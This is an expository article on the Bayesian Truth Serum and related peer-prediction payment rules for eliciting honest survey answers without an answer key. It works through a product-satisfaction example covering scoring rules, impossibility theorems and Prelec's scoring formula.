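# The Bayesian Truth Serum and the cost of asking respondents for predictions

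## What is the problem when answers cannot be checked?

The Bayesian Truth Serum is a method of paying people for honest answers to questions whose answers cannot be checked. The surveyor asks each participant for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, and computes the payment from both. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the method in 2004. It is one of a family of payment rules that score a person's report by how it fits the reports of others. Economists and computer scientists call these rules peer-prediction or peer-consistency mechanisms. Some of them ask only for an answer. Making predictions takes participants time and thought, so it matters whether predictions provide anything that the answer-only rules cannot.

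### A centre, its respondents and no answer key

In the standard model, a centre asks a question and pays respondents for their answers. Each respondent has private information, called a signal, such as a guest's experience of a hotel or a reading from a pollution sensor on someone's balcony. Respondents are usually people, though in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) they are language models. The centre sees only the answers, which are the signals respondents claim to have.

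An answer key can be missing for several reasons. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, separate questions that have no true answer, such as those about personal preferences, from questions whose answer lies in the far future or costs too much to find out. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds other cases. Experts can estimate what a policy would achieve, but nobody observes the outcome if the government rejects it. An employee can forecast whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, but if it does, no one will be left to pay for a correct warning. Even a public outcome is useless as a check when the respondent can control it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an admissions committee member with an effective veto, who can always make a negative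 rating come true.

Lehmann advises that when the centre can learn the truth in time, it should pay respondents by comparing their answers with the truth, without using other people's answers. Honesty is then a respondent's best choice whatever the others do. Many peer-consistency mechanisms guarantee only that honesty is best if the others are honest too, and Lehmann would keep them for cases where the centre can't learn the truth in time.

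People often tell the truth for nothing, but Miller and colleagues see two reasons the centre may need to pay for honest feedback. Forming and reporting an opinion takes effort that benefits others, and raters may prefer to be nice or fear retaliation for a bad review. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (Faltings, 2023) describes the result on review sites, where the satisfied majority stays silent and ratings cluster at the two extremes. A flat fee would bring in more reviews, but it would pay the same for a careful report as for a random one.

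The centre can use the fact that the respondents' signals have a common cause. Two buyers of the same camera may have different luck with it, but they are judging the same model, so one buyer's experience helps predict the other's.

A small example makes this exact. A product is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. A user of a good product is satisfied with probability 0.9, and a user of a bad one with probability 0.4. Once the quality is fixed, one user's luck is independent of another's. All users hold these same probabilities before they try the product, an assumption that goes by the name of the common prior. Before trying it, then, each of them puts the chance that any given user will be satisfied at

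0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

Trying the product changes that figure. A satisfied user now thinks, by Bayes' rule, that the product is good with probability 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The chance that another user is satisfied becomes

0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.85.

For a dissatisfied user the probability that the product is good falls to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40, and the chance that another user is satisfied becomes

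0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.60.

The figures 0.85 and 0.60 are posterior predictions, the probabilities a respondent assigns to another respondent's signal given their own. Signals are called stochastically relevant when different signals always lead to different posterior predictions. Miller and colleagues prove that this condition fails only by coincidence. In the example, it would fail if users were as likely to be satisfied with a bad product as with a good one, and their answers would then not be worth buying. Because the centre cannot observe a user's signal, it can rely only on the gap between 0.85 and 0.60 to test how well a claimed signal fits what other users report.

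### Paying for agreement

The obvious way to use that correlation is output agreement, which means picking another respondent at random and paying a dollar if the two answers match. Its best-known application, the ESP game, was a success. Von Ahn and Dabbish designed the game to collect labels for images and described it in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers who cannot communicate see the same picture and score points whenever both type the same word. They have two and a half minutes to agree on up to fifteen pictures. Because the picture is the only thing they share, the easiest way to match is to type something about it. In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

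However, the labels tended to be obvious. The designers had foreseen this and made each agreed word "taboo" the next time the picture came up, which pushed players towards more specific words. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2009) argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that this did not push players far enough. They wrote a program that guessed the next label from an image's existing labels, without looking at the image, and it agreed with its human partner on 69% of all images. Lehmann notes that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the partner will, does better to type "lynx".

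Paying for matches loses detail with pictures, but it can lose the whole answer with opinions. In the example, if the other users are honest and the centre pays one dollar for a match, a satisfied user expects 0.85 dollars from answering "satisfied" and 0.15 from answering "dissatisfied", and so tells the truth. A dissatisfied user thinks a peer is satisfied with probability 0.60. This user expects 0.40 dollars from the honest answer and 0.60 from the lie, and so lies. Both kinds of user answer "satisfied", and the centre learns nothing about the product.

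A payment rule has a truthful equilibrium if honesty is each respondent's best choice when the others are honest. Paying for agreement has no truthful equilibrium here. The dissatisfied user's experience doubled the probability of a dissatisfied peer, from 0.20 to 0.40, but a peer is still more likely to be satisfied. The rule rewards the more likely answer, however much the respondent's own experience has changed the odds, so the dissatisfied user does better by reporting satisfaction.

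Paying for agreement does not always discourage honesty. If the product were good with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, a dissatisfied user would put the probability of a satisfied peer at only 0.47, and would expect to earn more by reporting honestly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, state the general requirement that after seeing a signal, a respondent must think a peer more likely to report that same signal than any other. They consider this a strong condition for arbitrary signals but a natural one for comparisons. A reviewer who is asked which of two papers is better, and who starts with no reason to favour either, also has no prior reason to expect one answer to be more popular. Under a broad class of statistical models, Chen and colleagues prove that paying for agreement on such pairs makes honest rankings the best choice. Ratings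 of a single product with a strong reputation have no such guarantee. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, conclude that output agreement can elicit what is common knowledge among the respondents, which is often enough for labelling a picture. A bad experience with a well-regarded product is private knowledge, and a centre needs reports of this kind most.

### Proper scoring rules

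The solution comes from weather forecasting. It is not obvious how to pay for a forecast such as "60% chance of rain." Paying forecasters an amount equal to the probability they gave to what then happened encourages them to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average by saying 60%, but 0.60 by saying 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecast is one's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept in 1956. Two rules recur throughout the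 literature on unverifiable answers. Write p(x) for the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome x that occurred, and let the sum run over all possible outcomes y:

- Logarithmic rule: S(p, x) = ln p(x)
- Quadratic rule: S(p, x) = 2p(x) − Σ p(y)²

Let q be the forecaster's true belief and p the stated one. Under the quadratic rule, stating p instead of q lowers the expected payment by Σ (q(y) − p(y))², the squared distance between the two. Under the logarithmic rule, it lowers the expected payment by Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both losses are zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by stating q. In the rain example, the quadratic rule pays 0.52 on average for the honest 60% and 0.20 for the exaggerated 100%.

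The centre can multiply all payments by a positive number or add a constant to them without disturbing the incentive. The two rules differ most in the treatment of confident mistakes. The logarithmic payment falls without limit as p(x) approaches zero, whereas the quadratic payment never drops below −1. (Many statisticians write the same rules with the sign reversed, as penalties that the forecaster tries to keep small.)

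A scoring rule rates a weather forecast by comparing it with the actual weather. The centre cannot score answers to an opinion survey this way, because it has no observed outcome to compare them with.

### The peer-prediction method

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser use another respondent's answer in place of a checkable outcome. They circulated the idea in a working paper in August 2002 and published the full method in 2005, in the journal version of *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The respondent gives an answer but no probability. The centre uses the common prior to compute what somebody with the reported signal would predict about the answer of a second respondent, the peer. It then scores this prediction against the peer's actual answer.

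In the product example with the quadratic rule, if a user answers "dissatisfied", the centre assigns that user a prediction of 0.60 for a satisfied peer and 0.40 for a dissatisfied one. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The payment is then 2 × 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the peer answers "satisfied" and 2 × 0.40 − 0.52 = 0.28 if the peer answers "dissatisfied". The same steps for a user who answers "satisfied" give the rest of the table.

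| User's answer | Prediction the centre computes (satisfied / dissatisfied) | Payment if the peer answers "satisfied" | Payment if the peer answers "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "satisfied" | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.955 | −0.445 |
| "dissatisfied" | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

A dissatisfied user expects an honest peer to answer "satisfied" with probability 0.60. The user's expected score is 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.52 for telling the truth and 0.60 × 0.955 − 0.40 × 0.445 = 0.395 for lying. A satisfied user expects 0.745 for the truth and 0.62 for the lie. In both cases lying lowers the expected score by 0.125, which is the squared distance between the two predictions, so the advantage of honesty grows as a signal reveals more about other people. Honesty also scores higher under the logarithmic rule, where the dissatisfied user expects −0.67 for the truth and −0.86 for the lie.

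The general proof works the same way. If the peer is honest, the respondent's beliefs about the peer's answer are the posterior prediction. A strictly proper rule pays most for that prediction, and under stochastic relevance only the honest answer leads the centre to it. Miller and colleagues stress that respondents do not need to follow this reasoning. They only need to trust the centre to update correctly and expect the others to be honest. The second condition matters because everyone giving the same answer regardless of experience can also be stable.

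Rescaling the payments solves some practical problems. Adding 0.445 to every entry in the table ensures that no user ever owes money, and multiplying the entries can make it worthwhile for users to form an opinion. A user who answers "satisfied" without trying the product expects to receive 0.80 × 0.955 − 0.20 × 0.445 = 0.675, while one who tries it and reports honestly expects 0.80 × 0.745 + 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.70. If the effort of trying the product is equivalent to losing 0.50, the centre has to multiply the payments by more than 20 before the difference of 0.025 covers it. With three or more respondents, the centre can also make the payments sum to zero by charging each one to a respondent whose answer did not affect it.

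### What the centre has to know

The difficulty now falls entirely on the centre, which must have the prior before it can pay anyone. The predictions 0.85 and 0.60 in the table come from that prior.

Faltings classifies mechanisms by whether they are minimal, meaning they collect only the answer, and whether they are detail-free, meaning they work without the centre knowing the respondents' prior. Output agreement is both, but it has no truthful equilibrium in cases like the example. The peer-prediction method has one in those cases and is minimal, but it is not detail-free.

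Miller and colleagues suggest that the centre estimate the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without the mechanism, the centre does not need it, and if they did not, their ratings are a poor guide to the prior. Waggoner and Chen also question the assumption that people with the same signal make the same prediction. Two diners who both give a restaurant four stars may expect quite different ratings from others, because one of them is hard to please or particularly fond of Chinese food. A centre that assigns both the same prediction will get the incentives wrong for at least one of them. These objections seem to have mattered in practice. Faltings reported in 2023 that nobody had ever put the peer-prediction method to practical use, and blamed the need to know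 respondents' posterior beliefs and the requirement that those beliefs be the same for everyone.

In 2004, Prelec proposed asking respondents for the information that the centre lacks. In the example, a dissatisfied user would answer "dissatisfied" and predict that about 60% of the others will be satisfied, while a satisfied user would predict 85%. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had to supply these two numbers from outside. Prelec still assumes that respondents share a common prior, but the centre no longer has to know it. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore detail-free, but it is not minimal, because respondents must give a prediction as well as an answer.

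## Why is the answer alone not enough?

No table of payments for pairs of answers makes honesty the most profitable choice in every population, so a centre that doesn't know the prior can't choose a table that is sure to work. This is true of output agreement, the peer-prediction table, and the infinitely many other possible tables. With two possible answers, the proof takes only a little algebra.

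### One table, one threshold

Let t(a, b) be the payment to a user who answers a when the peer answers b, and write S for "satisfied" and D for "dissatisfied". A user believes that the peer will answer "satisfied" with probability p. Saying "satisfied" instead of "dissatisfied" then changes this user's expected payment by

G(p) = p × [t(S,S) − t(D,S)] + (1 − p) × [t(S,D) − t(D,D)].

The four payments are fixed, so G is a straight line in p. Write A for t(S,S) − t(D,S), the advantage of matching a satisfied peer, and B for t(D,D) − t(S,D), the advantage of matching a dissatisfied one. The formula becomes G(p) = (A + B)p − B. If A + B is positive, the line crosses zero at p = B / (A + B). Users whose p is above this threshold do best to say "satisfied", and users below it do best to say "dissatisfied". Satisfied users have the higher p, so the table can separate them from dissatisfied users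 only if G rises with p. If A + B is zero or negative, G does not rise and the table is useless.

In the product example, when the peer is honest, p is 0.85 for a satisfied user and 0.60 for a dissatisfied one, so honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.85. Output agreement has A = B = 1 and a threshold of 0.50, which is too low. The peer-prediction table with the quadratic rule has A = 0.275 and B = 0.725, so its threshold is 0.725, halfway between the two values of p. With the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 0.74.

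Suppose the centre now uses the quadratic table for a less reputable product, which is good with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, and nothing else changes. A satisfied user of this product predicts a satisfied peer with probability 0.70, and a dissatisfied user predicts one with probability 0.45. Both figures are below 0.725, so the satisfied user gains 0.025 by claiming to be dissatisfied.

Every other threshold also fails for some products. A posterior prediction is a weighted average of the satisfaction rates for good and bad products. If even a bad product satisfies its users more often than the threshold, satisfied and dissatisfied users both make predictions above it, so everyone says "satisfied". This happens, for example, with a threshold of 0.725 and satisfaction rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a more popular product can always cause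 it again, unless the threshold is so high that nobody ever says "satisfied".

### The general impossibility

In *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, Jurca and Faltings (2011) proved that, for any finite number of possible answers, no payment function makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior if the payment can depend only on the respondent's answer, one other answer from the same round and a public tally of answers from earlier rounds. The proof assumes that respondents cannot collude, that they share a prior the centre does not know, and that their opinions are independent draws from the same population. It also assumes that those who hold an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to the self-predicting condition, which says that a respondent's own opinion raises the probability they give to that same answer proportionally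 more than the probability they give to any other.

The word "strict" excludes the flat fee, under which honesty is as good as anything else but no better.

The proof uses two populations in which people with different opinions have identical beliefs about everyone else. In the product example, suppose users start with a weight of 2.4 on "satisfied" and 0.6 on "dissatisfied" (a Dirichlet prior), and add 1 to the weight of whatever they experience. These weights reproduce the earlier figures of 2.4/3 = 0.80 before trying the product, 3.4/4 = 0.85 after a good experience and 2.4/4 = 0.60 after a bad one. Now take a rival product for which users start with 1.4 on "satisfied" and 1.6 on "dissatisfied". A satisfied user of the rival and a dissatisfied user of the original product both end up with weights of 2.4 and 1.6. They have the same expectations about other people's answers, so the same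 payment rule gives them the same reason to choose one answer over the other, even though that answer is a lie for one of them.

Comparing each answer with more peers' answers does not help, because these two users agree about the whole population. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) swapped the labels of two answers to extend the impossibility to payments that use all the reports. In the product example, the swap gives a product that disappoints its users as reliably as the original pleases them, with predictions of 0.40 and 0.15 for a satisfied peer. A single threshold would have to lie both between 0.60 and 0.85 and between 0.15 and 0.40, which is impossible.

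The same problem arises with measurements. In *Information Elicitation Mechanisms for Statistical Estimation*, Kong, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2020) consider respondents who each take a noisy reading of an unknown quantity, with both the quantity and the noise normally distributed. Suppose a respondent's prior has mean 0 and variance 3, and the noise has variance 1. After a reading of 4, this respondent expects the other readings to average 3. So does someone who reads 3 and has no prior idea of the quantity. If the centre pays for closeness to other readings, both will report 3. Kong and colleagues prove that no rule collecting only readings makes honesty a strict equilibrium for all normal priors, however many people take part. If taking a reading requires effort, even the flat fee stops working.

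### More than two answers

With three possible answers, a belief about the peer consists of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one answer. The expected payment for each answer is still linear in the belief, so the payment rule divides the triangle into cells with straight edges, one for each answer. Respondents maximize their expected payment by giving the answer whose cell contains their belief. With two answers, the triangle becomes a line from 0 to 1, and the threshold is the boundary between the two cells.

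Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, proved that the cells always form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each cell has one site, and each point belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a fixed weight for that site. Conversely, every power diagram comes from some payment rule. A minimal mechanism can therefore be truthful only if the beliefs that go with each answer fit inside that answer's cell in some power diagram. If the beliefs that go with one answer surround some of those that go with another, no payment rule can separate them.

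In one of their examples, the possible answers are a, b and c. A respondent who holds c thinks a peer will give these answers with probabilities 0.20, 0.55 and 0.25. Under output agreement, the cells depend only on which answer is most likely, so this respondent reports b. The centre could instead pay more for matching on rarer answers by dividing the payment for a match by a benchmark, such as 0.30 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.15 for c. The expected payments become 0.67, 1.00 and 1.67, and the respondent reports c. But a respondent who holds b and has the same probabilities would now report c as well. The centre can move the boundaries between cells within the limits of the geometry, but it needs a reason to choose one placement over another.

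Cleverer formulas don't remove this need. Frongillo and Witkowski show that every minimal mechanism is equivalent to the peer-prediction method with some proper scoring rule. They also show that output agreement is essentially the only rule that is truthful for everyone who thinks their own answer is the most common.

Respondents do not have to share the same beliefs, as long as each belief falls in the right cell. With a threshold of 0.725, a dissatisfied user who predicts 0.50 and another who predicts 0.70 both tell the truth. This weakens the objection that two diners who give a restaurant four stars may have different expectations of how others will rate it. The centre still needs to know roughly where beliefs lie.

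### What a prediction supplies

The threshold has to lie between the respondents' posterior predictions, and the centre can learn these by asking for them. In a large group of honest users of the original product, the average prediction will be about 0.825 if the product is good and 0.70 if it is bad, and either average would work as a threshold. Users of the less reputable product report 0.45 or 0.70, so their average falls between those values. Asking for predictions therefore gives the centre a threshold that adjusts to the population, which a fixed table cannot provide.

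A simple rule for three users shows that such a line is enough when there are two answers. A user who says "satisfied" receives one dollar if a second user also says so and, either way, pays in dollars the probability of satisfaction that a third user predicted. A user who says "dissatisfied" receives and pays nothing. If the others are honest, a satisfied user expects the third user's prediction to average 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.8125, and so expects to gain 0.85 − 0.8125 = 0.0375 dollars by telling the truth. A dissatisfied user expects it to average 0.75, and so expects to lose 0.15 dollars by lying. The centre can pay for the predictions with a proper scoring rule, scoring each one against another user's answer.

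The predictions also separate the two users whom Jurca and Faltings' construction makes indistinguishable. Both users predict 0.60, but the dissatisfied user of the original product knows that others will predict 0.60 or 0.85, while the satisfied user of the rival knows that others will predict 0.60 or 0.35. The average prediction is therefore above 0.60 for the original product and below it for the rival, so each user now does best to tell the truth.

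In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2012) gave a rule that uses both answers and predictions and makes honesty a strict equilibrium for two-answer questions with as few as three respondents. For longer lists of answers, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) show that asking for a prediction as well restores truthfulness under the self-predicting condition, where the answer alone fails. Some assumptions are still needed even with predictions. Radanovic and Faltings also find that if signals may change beliefs in any way, no rule that scores the answer and the prediction separately is truthful.

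A dividing line can also come from sources other than predictions. The peer-prediction method computes one from a prior that the centre already has. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) takes it from the tally of earlier answers. Jurca and Faltings' theorem already allows for a tally, so this works only if respondents' beliefs are known to be close to it. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) points out that rules using the answers to similar questions can be both minimal and independent of the prior. In a Bayesian market, the line is a price at which respondents bet on how common an answer will be.

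### What the impossibility leaves open

The theorems concern rules that must work for every prior, but a centre often knows something about the respondents' priors. Radanovic and Faltings give the example of people in the same restaurant who count the customers. Each person thinks others are most likely to report the same count as theirs, so output agreement is truthful. For measurements, Kong and colleagues find an exception when respondents have no prior idea of the quantity. Each respondent's own reading is then their best guess of everyone else's, so the centre can reward readings for being close to each other.

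A centre can also tolerate some lies. Jurca and Faltings propose "helpful reporting", in which the centre publishes a running tally and pays for a match in inverse proportion to the answer's share of the tally. With two answers, the threshold equals the current share of "satisfied". If the tally starts at 50%, dissatisfied users of the original product lie, but their lies raise the share of "satisfied", and once it passes 60% they do better to tell the truth. The tally eventually converges on the true distribution of opinions if respondents keep learning from it.

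Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, drop that requirement. Their centre tries different thresholds on successive small groups and measures how often the answers disagree. In the product example, there is no disagreement when the threshold is below 0.60, because everyone says "satisfied", or above 0.85, because everyone says "dissatisfied". Users are honest when the threshold is in between, and 18% of pairs then disagree if the product is good and 48% if it is bad. The centre can therefore search for the threshold with the most disagreement without knowing anyone's beliefs. It uses an algorithm designed to find the best of several slot machines while playing them.

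The expected number of dishonest answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of respondents, n. Radanovic and Faltings prove that no minimal mechanism with such limited knowledge can do better. They contrast this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which collects n extra reports. In a large poll, there are far fewer dishonest answers than that, and their share of all answers shrinks towards zero. A small poll might end before the search for a threshold does. With 20 candidate thresholds and groups of ten, trying each threshold once takes 200 respondents. The method also depends on respondents settling on a smaller set of answers when the threshold is wrong, as they do here when everyone says "satisfied". The paper leaves protection against collusion to future work.

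A third option is to ask each respondent for a single value, which need not be their signal. Kong and colleagues ask a random half of a large group for their signals and the other half for their expectation of other people's signals. The centre scores each half against reports from both, and honesty is a strict equilibrium for normal priors. Each person answers only one question, but the centre still has to collect predictions from half the group. The guarantee holds in the limit of an infinitely large group, and Kong and colleagues leave open whether any design with one value per person can work in a small group.

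### Effort in peer selection

A recent result extends the argument from honesty to effort. In peer selection, a group chooses the best of its own members' proposals, as when a conference asks authors to review each other's papers. Designers usually make these systems strategyproof, so that reviewers can never improve their own paper's chances by misreporting their opinion of others. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) proves that a system which treats reviewers alike and collects only their evaluations cannot be strategyproof and also reward careful reading. If one evaluation gave a reviewer's own paper a better chance than another, a reviewer who believed the other would have a reason to lie. A strategyproof system must therefore give the reviewer's paper the same chance whatever the review says. Since reading takes time and a random review does equally well, a reviewer who cares only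 about being selected will not read the papers.

Lyon and colleagues also state the theorem for the weaker requirement that honesty be an equilibrium, but their proof for this case assumes that a reviewer's opinion is unrelated to the opinions of others. Without that assumption, the conclusion does not follow. In the product example, experiences are correlated and the centre knows the prior, so it can use the peer-prediction table to reward users for trying the product while collecting only their answers. The theorem still holds for strategyproof systems. For other systems, it is best read as another reason why a centre without the prior needs more information.

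As a remedy, Lyon and colleagues propose asking reviewers to predict what share of a paper's reviewers will approve it. A lottery fills a few of the conference places, and reviewers with better scores for their reviews and predictions have better odds of winning. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning it is a reviewer's best choice if the others are honest, but it is no longer the best choice whatever others do. In simulations with 120 participants and 20 places, the incentive was weak. Even under favourable settings, accurate predictors gained only about 20% more than poor ones, and the quality of the selected group fell as more places went to the lottery. Lyon and colleagues recommend reserving few places for it.

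Lyon and colleagues also report a pilot at a workshop with 53 submissions, where reviewers looked briefly at six papers each and predicted their final average scores. The predictions were off by 0.69 points on average on a five-point scale. The researchers take this as a sign that reviewers can predict each other's scores fairly well, though they do not compare it with the error from guessing the same middling score for every paper.

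## How does the Bayesian Truth Serum score answers and predictions?

Once a centre has both answers and predictions, it can compare how common each answer is with how common people expected it to be. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving the highest scores to answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". A minority opinion can score well if people expected the minority to be even smaller. The three-user rule described earlier is similar, because it rewards the difference between actual and predicted satisfaction. Prelec's rule instead uses the logarithm of a ratio and can handle questions with any number of answers.

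### From two reports to one score

Each respondent chooses one answer from a list and predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. From these reports, the centre computes two quantities for every answer k:

- f(k), the share of respondents who gave answer k
- g(k), the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, which the centre finds by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and then reversing the logarithm

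A respondent who answered a and predicted the shares p(k) receives two scores:

- Information score: ln( f(a) / g(a) )
- Prediction score: Σ f(k) × ln( p(k) / f(k) ), summed over all answers k

The total score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight that the centre chooses. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) presents a version in which α is one.

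The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted, and negative when it is rarer. The prediction score is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the predicted ones. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

The prediction score is a form of the logarithmic scoring rule. The centre scores a respondent's prediction against every answer, averages the scores, and subtracts an amount that the respondent cannot influence. Respondents therefore maximise their expected score by predicting honestly. In the running example, a dissatisfied user knows that the share of satisfied users will be either 90% or 40%. This user's best prediction is still the expected share, 60%, because the expected score depends only on that share.

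The geometric mean comes from the same kind of averaging. The centre would get the same information score if it divided an answer's actual share by each peer's prediction and averaged the logarithms of the ratios. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the Bayesian Truth Serum to the training of language models, points out that disagreement about an answer raises its information score, because the geometric mean of differing predictions is lower than their ordinary average. A single prediction of 0% makes the geometric mean zero and the score infinite, so a centre that uses the formula has to rule out such predictions.

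In a very large group, one person's reports have no noticeable effect on f or g, so a respondent's answer affects only their information score and their prediction affects only their prediction score. They can choose each report separately, and any positive weight α preserves the incentive to be honest in both.

### The example in a large group

Suppose that a very large number of users try the product from the running example, and that all of them are honest. Satisfied users predict 85% satisfaction and dissatisfied users predict 60%. If the product is good, 90% of users are satisfied, so the geometric mean of the predictions for "satisfied" is

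0.85^0.9 × 0.60^0.1 = 0.8209.

The information score for "satisfied" is then ln(0.90 / 0.8209) = 0.092. The same steps give the rest of the table. The prediction scores are for users who gave the answer honestly, and the totals use a weight of one.

| Product | Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "satisfied" | 0.90 | 0.8209 | +0.092 | −0.011 | +0.081 |
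| Good | "dissatisfied" | 0.10 | 0.1655 | −0.504 | −0.226 | −0.730 |
| Bad | "satisfied" | 0.40 | 0.6897 | −0.545 | −0.530 | −1.075 |
| Bad | "dissatisfied" | 0.60 | 0.2702 | +0.798 | −0.081 | +0.717 |

Users do not know which half of the table applies to them, but both satisfied and dissatisfied users expect a higher information score from telling the truth. A dissatisfied user thinks the product is good with probability 0.40 and bad with probability 0.60. The expected score is 0.40 × (−0.504) + 0.60 × 0.798 = 0.28 for the honest answer and 0.40 × 0.092 + 0.60 × (−0.545) = −0.29 for the lie. A satisfied user, who thinks the product is good with probability 0.90, expects 0.03 from answering honestly and −0.37 from lying.

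Honest answers score higher than lies only on average. If the product is good, dissatisfied users who told the truth score −0.50, and would have scored 0.09 by lying. They accept this risk because their own experience makes them think the product is more likely to be bad.

Unlike output agreement, the Bayesian Truth Serum can reward a dissatisfied user for answering "dissatisfied" even though a peer is more likely to be satisfied. The answer only has to be more common than people predicted, which is possible even if it is a minority answer.

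### Why people expect others to underestimate their opinion

A dissatisfied user expects 40% of the others to be dissatisfied too. Those others will predict 40% dissatisfaction, as this user does, but the remaining 60% will be satisfied and will predict only 15%. The user therefore expects the average prediction to be

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.25,

which is well below 40%. A satisfied user does the same calculation for "satisfied" and expects an actual share of 85% and an average prediction of about 81%. Each kind of user believes that the others, taken together, underestimate how many people share their experience.

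They have a good reason to believe this, because a bad experience is evidence that bad experiences are common. People who had a good experience lack this evidence, so they predict fewer bad experiences and lower the average prediction.

This explanation is enough when there are two possible answers, but not when there are three. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 10% of users are delighted, 50% are satisfied and 40% are disappointed. If it is bad, nobody is delighted, 30% are satisfied and 70% are disappointed. A satisfied user expects 42.5% of users to be satisfied and the average prediction to be 40.3%, so the user expects others to underestimate that answer. But the user also expects 6.3% to be delighted and the average prediction to be 5.1%, which is a larger underestimate in proportion. A satisfied user who considered only the ratio of each expected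 share to its expected average prediction would claim to be delighted.

This would be a serious mistake under Prelec's rule, because if the product is bad, the actual share of delighted users is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The average surprise therefore cannot establish that honesty is best, and the proof must account for the logarithm's effect in each possible outcome.

### What Prelec assumed and proved

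The theorem depends on five assumptions:

- All respondents share a common prior over the possible frequencies of the signals in the population.
- Once the frequencies are fixed, each respondent's signal is an independent draw from them. It follows that the respondents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them would not change the prior.
- Signals are stochastically relevant, and respondents with the same signal make the same posterior prediction.
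- The group is infinitely large.
- Respondents want only to maximize their expected scores.

Under these assumptions, a respondent maximizes their expected score by answering and predicting honestly if everyone else is honest, so the Bayesian Truth Serum has a truthful equilibrium whatever the common prior is. Jurca and Faltings' theorem rules out this kind of guarantee when the centre collects only answers.

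*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that Prelec's original theorem does not establish that the truthful equilibrium is unique. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues later showed, in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (2019), that it is the only strict equilibrium apart from relabellings. In a relabelling, everyone swaps the names of the answers in the same way, for example by saying "satisfied" when they mean "dissatisfied". Non-strict equilibria, in which people are indifferent between some of their choices, may still exist.

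The assumption of an infinite group is the least realistic. The theorem also holds for finite groups above a certain size, but that size depends on the prior, which the centre does not know. In small groups, answering honestly may not be the best choice.

### A proof from information theory

Prelec proved the theorem with algebra. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, made the result easier to understand by comparing two forecasters who try to predict a respondent's answer. One knows the true frequencies of the signals, while the other is a randomly chosen peer who knows only their own signal. If both are paid by the logarithmic rule, the respondent's expected information score is exactly the amount by which the first forecaster outperforms the second.

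When everyone is honest, both forecasters make the best predictions they can. The peer's signal would not help the first one, because signals are independent once the frequencies are fixed. The difference between their payments is therefore the value of learning the true frequencies to someone who already knows the peer's signal. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information. If F stands for the true frequencies, A for the respondent's answer and B for the peer's signal, it is

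I(A; F | B) = the expected value of ln( P(A | F, B) / P(A | B) ).

The mutual information measures how much information the answer and the frequencies provide about each other beyond what the peer's signal provides. In the product example, the expected score is 0.0283 for the 80% of users who expect to be satisfied and 0.2773 for the 20% who expect to be dissatisfied. The mutual information is the weighted average of these scores, 0.80 × 0.0283 + 0.20 × 0.2773 = 0.078.

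A respondent who lies chooses an answer based on their signal, possibly with a coin toss, and has no other information about the true frequencies. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing a signal in this way can never increase the information it carries about something else. For instance, if a user answers "satisfied" after every good experience and after half of the bad ones, the mutual information falls from 0.078 to 0.032.

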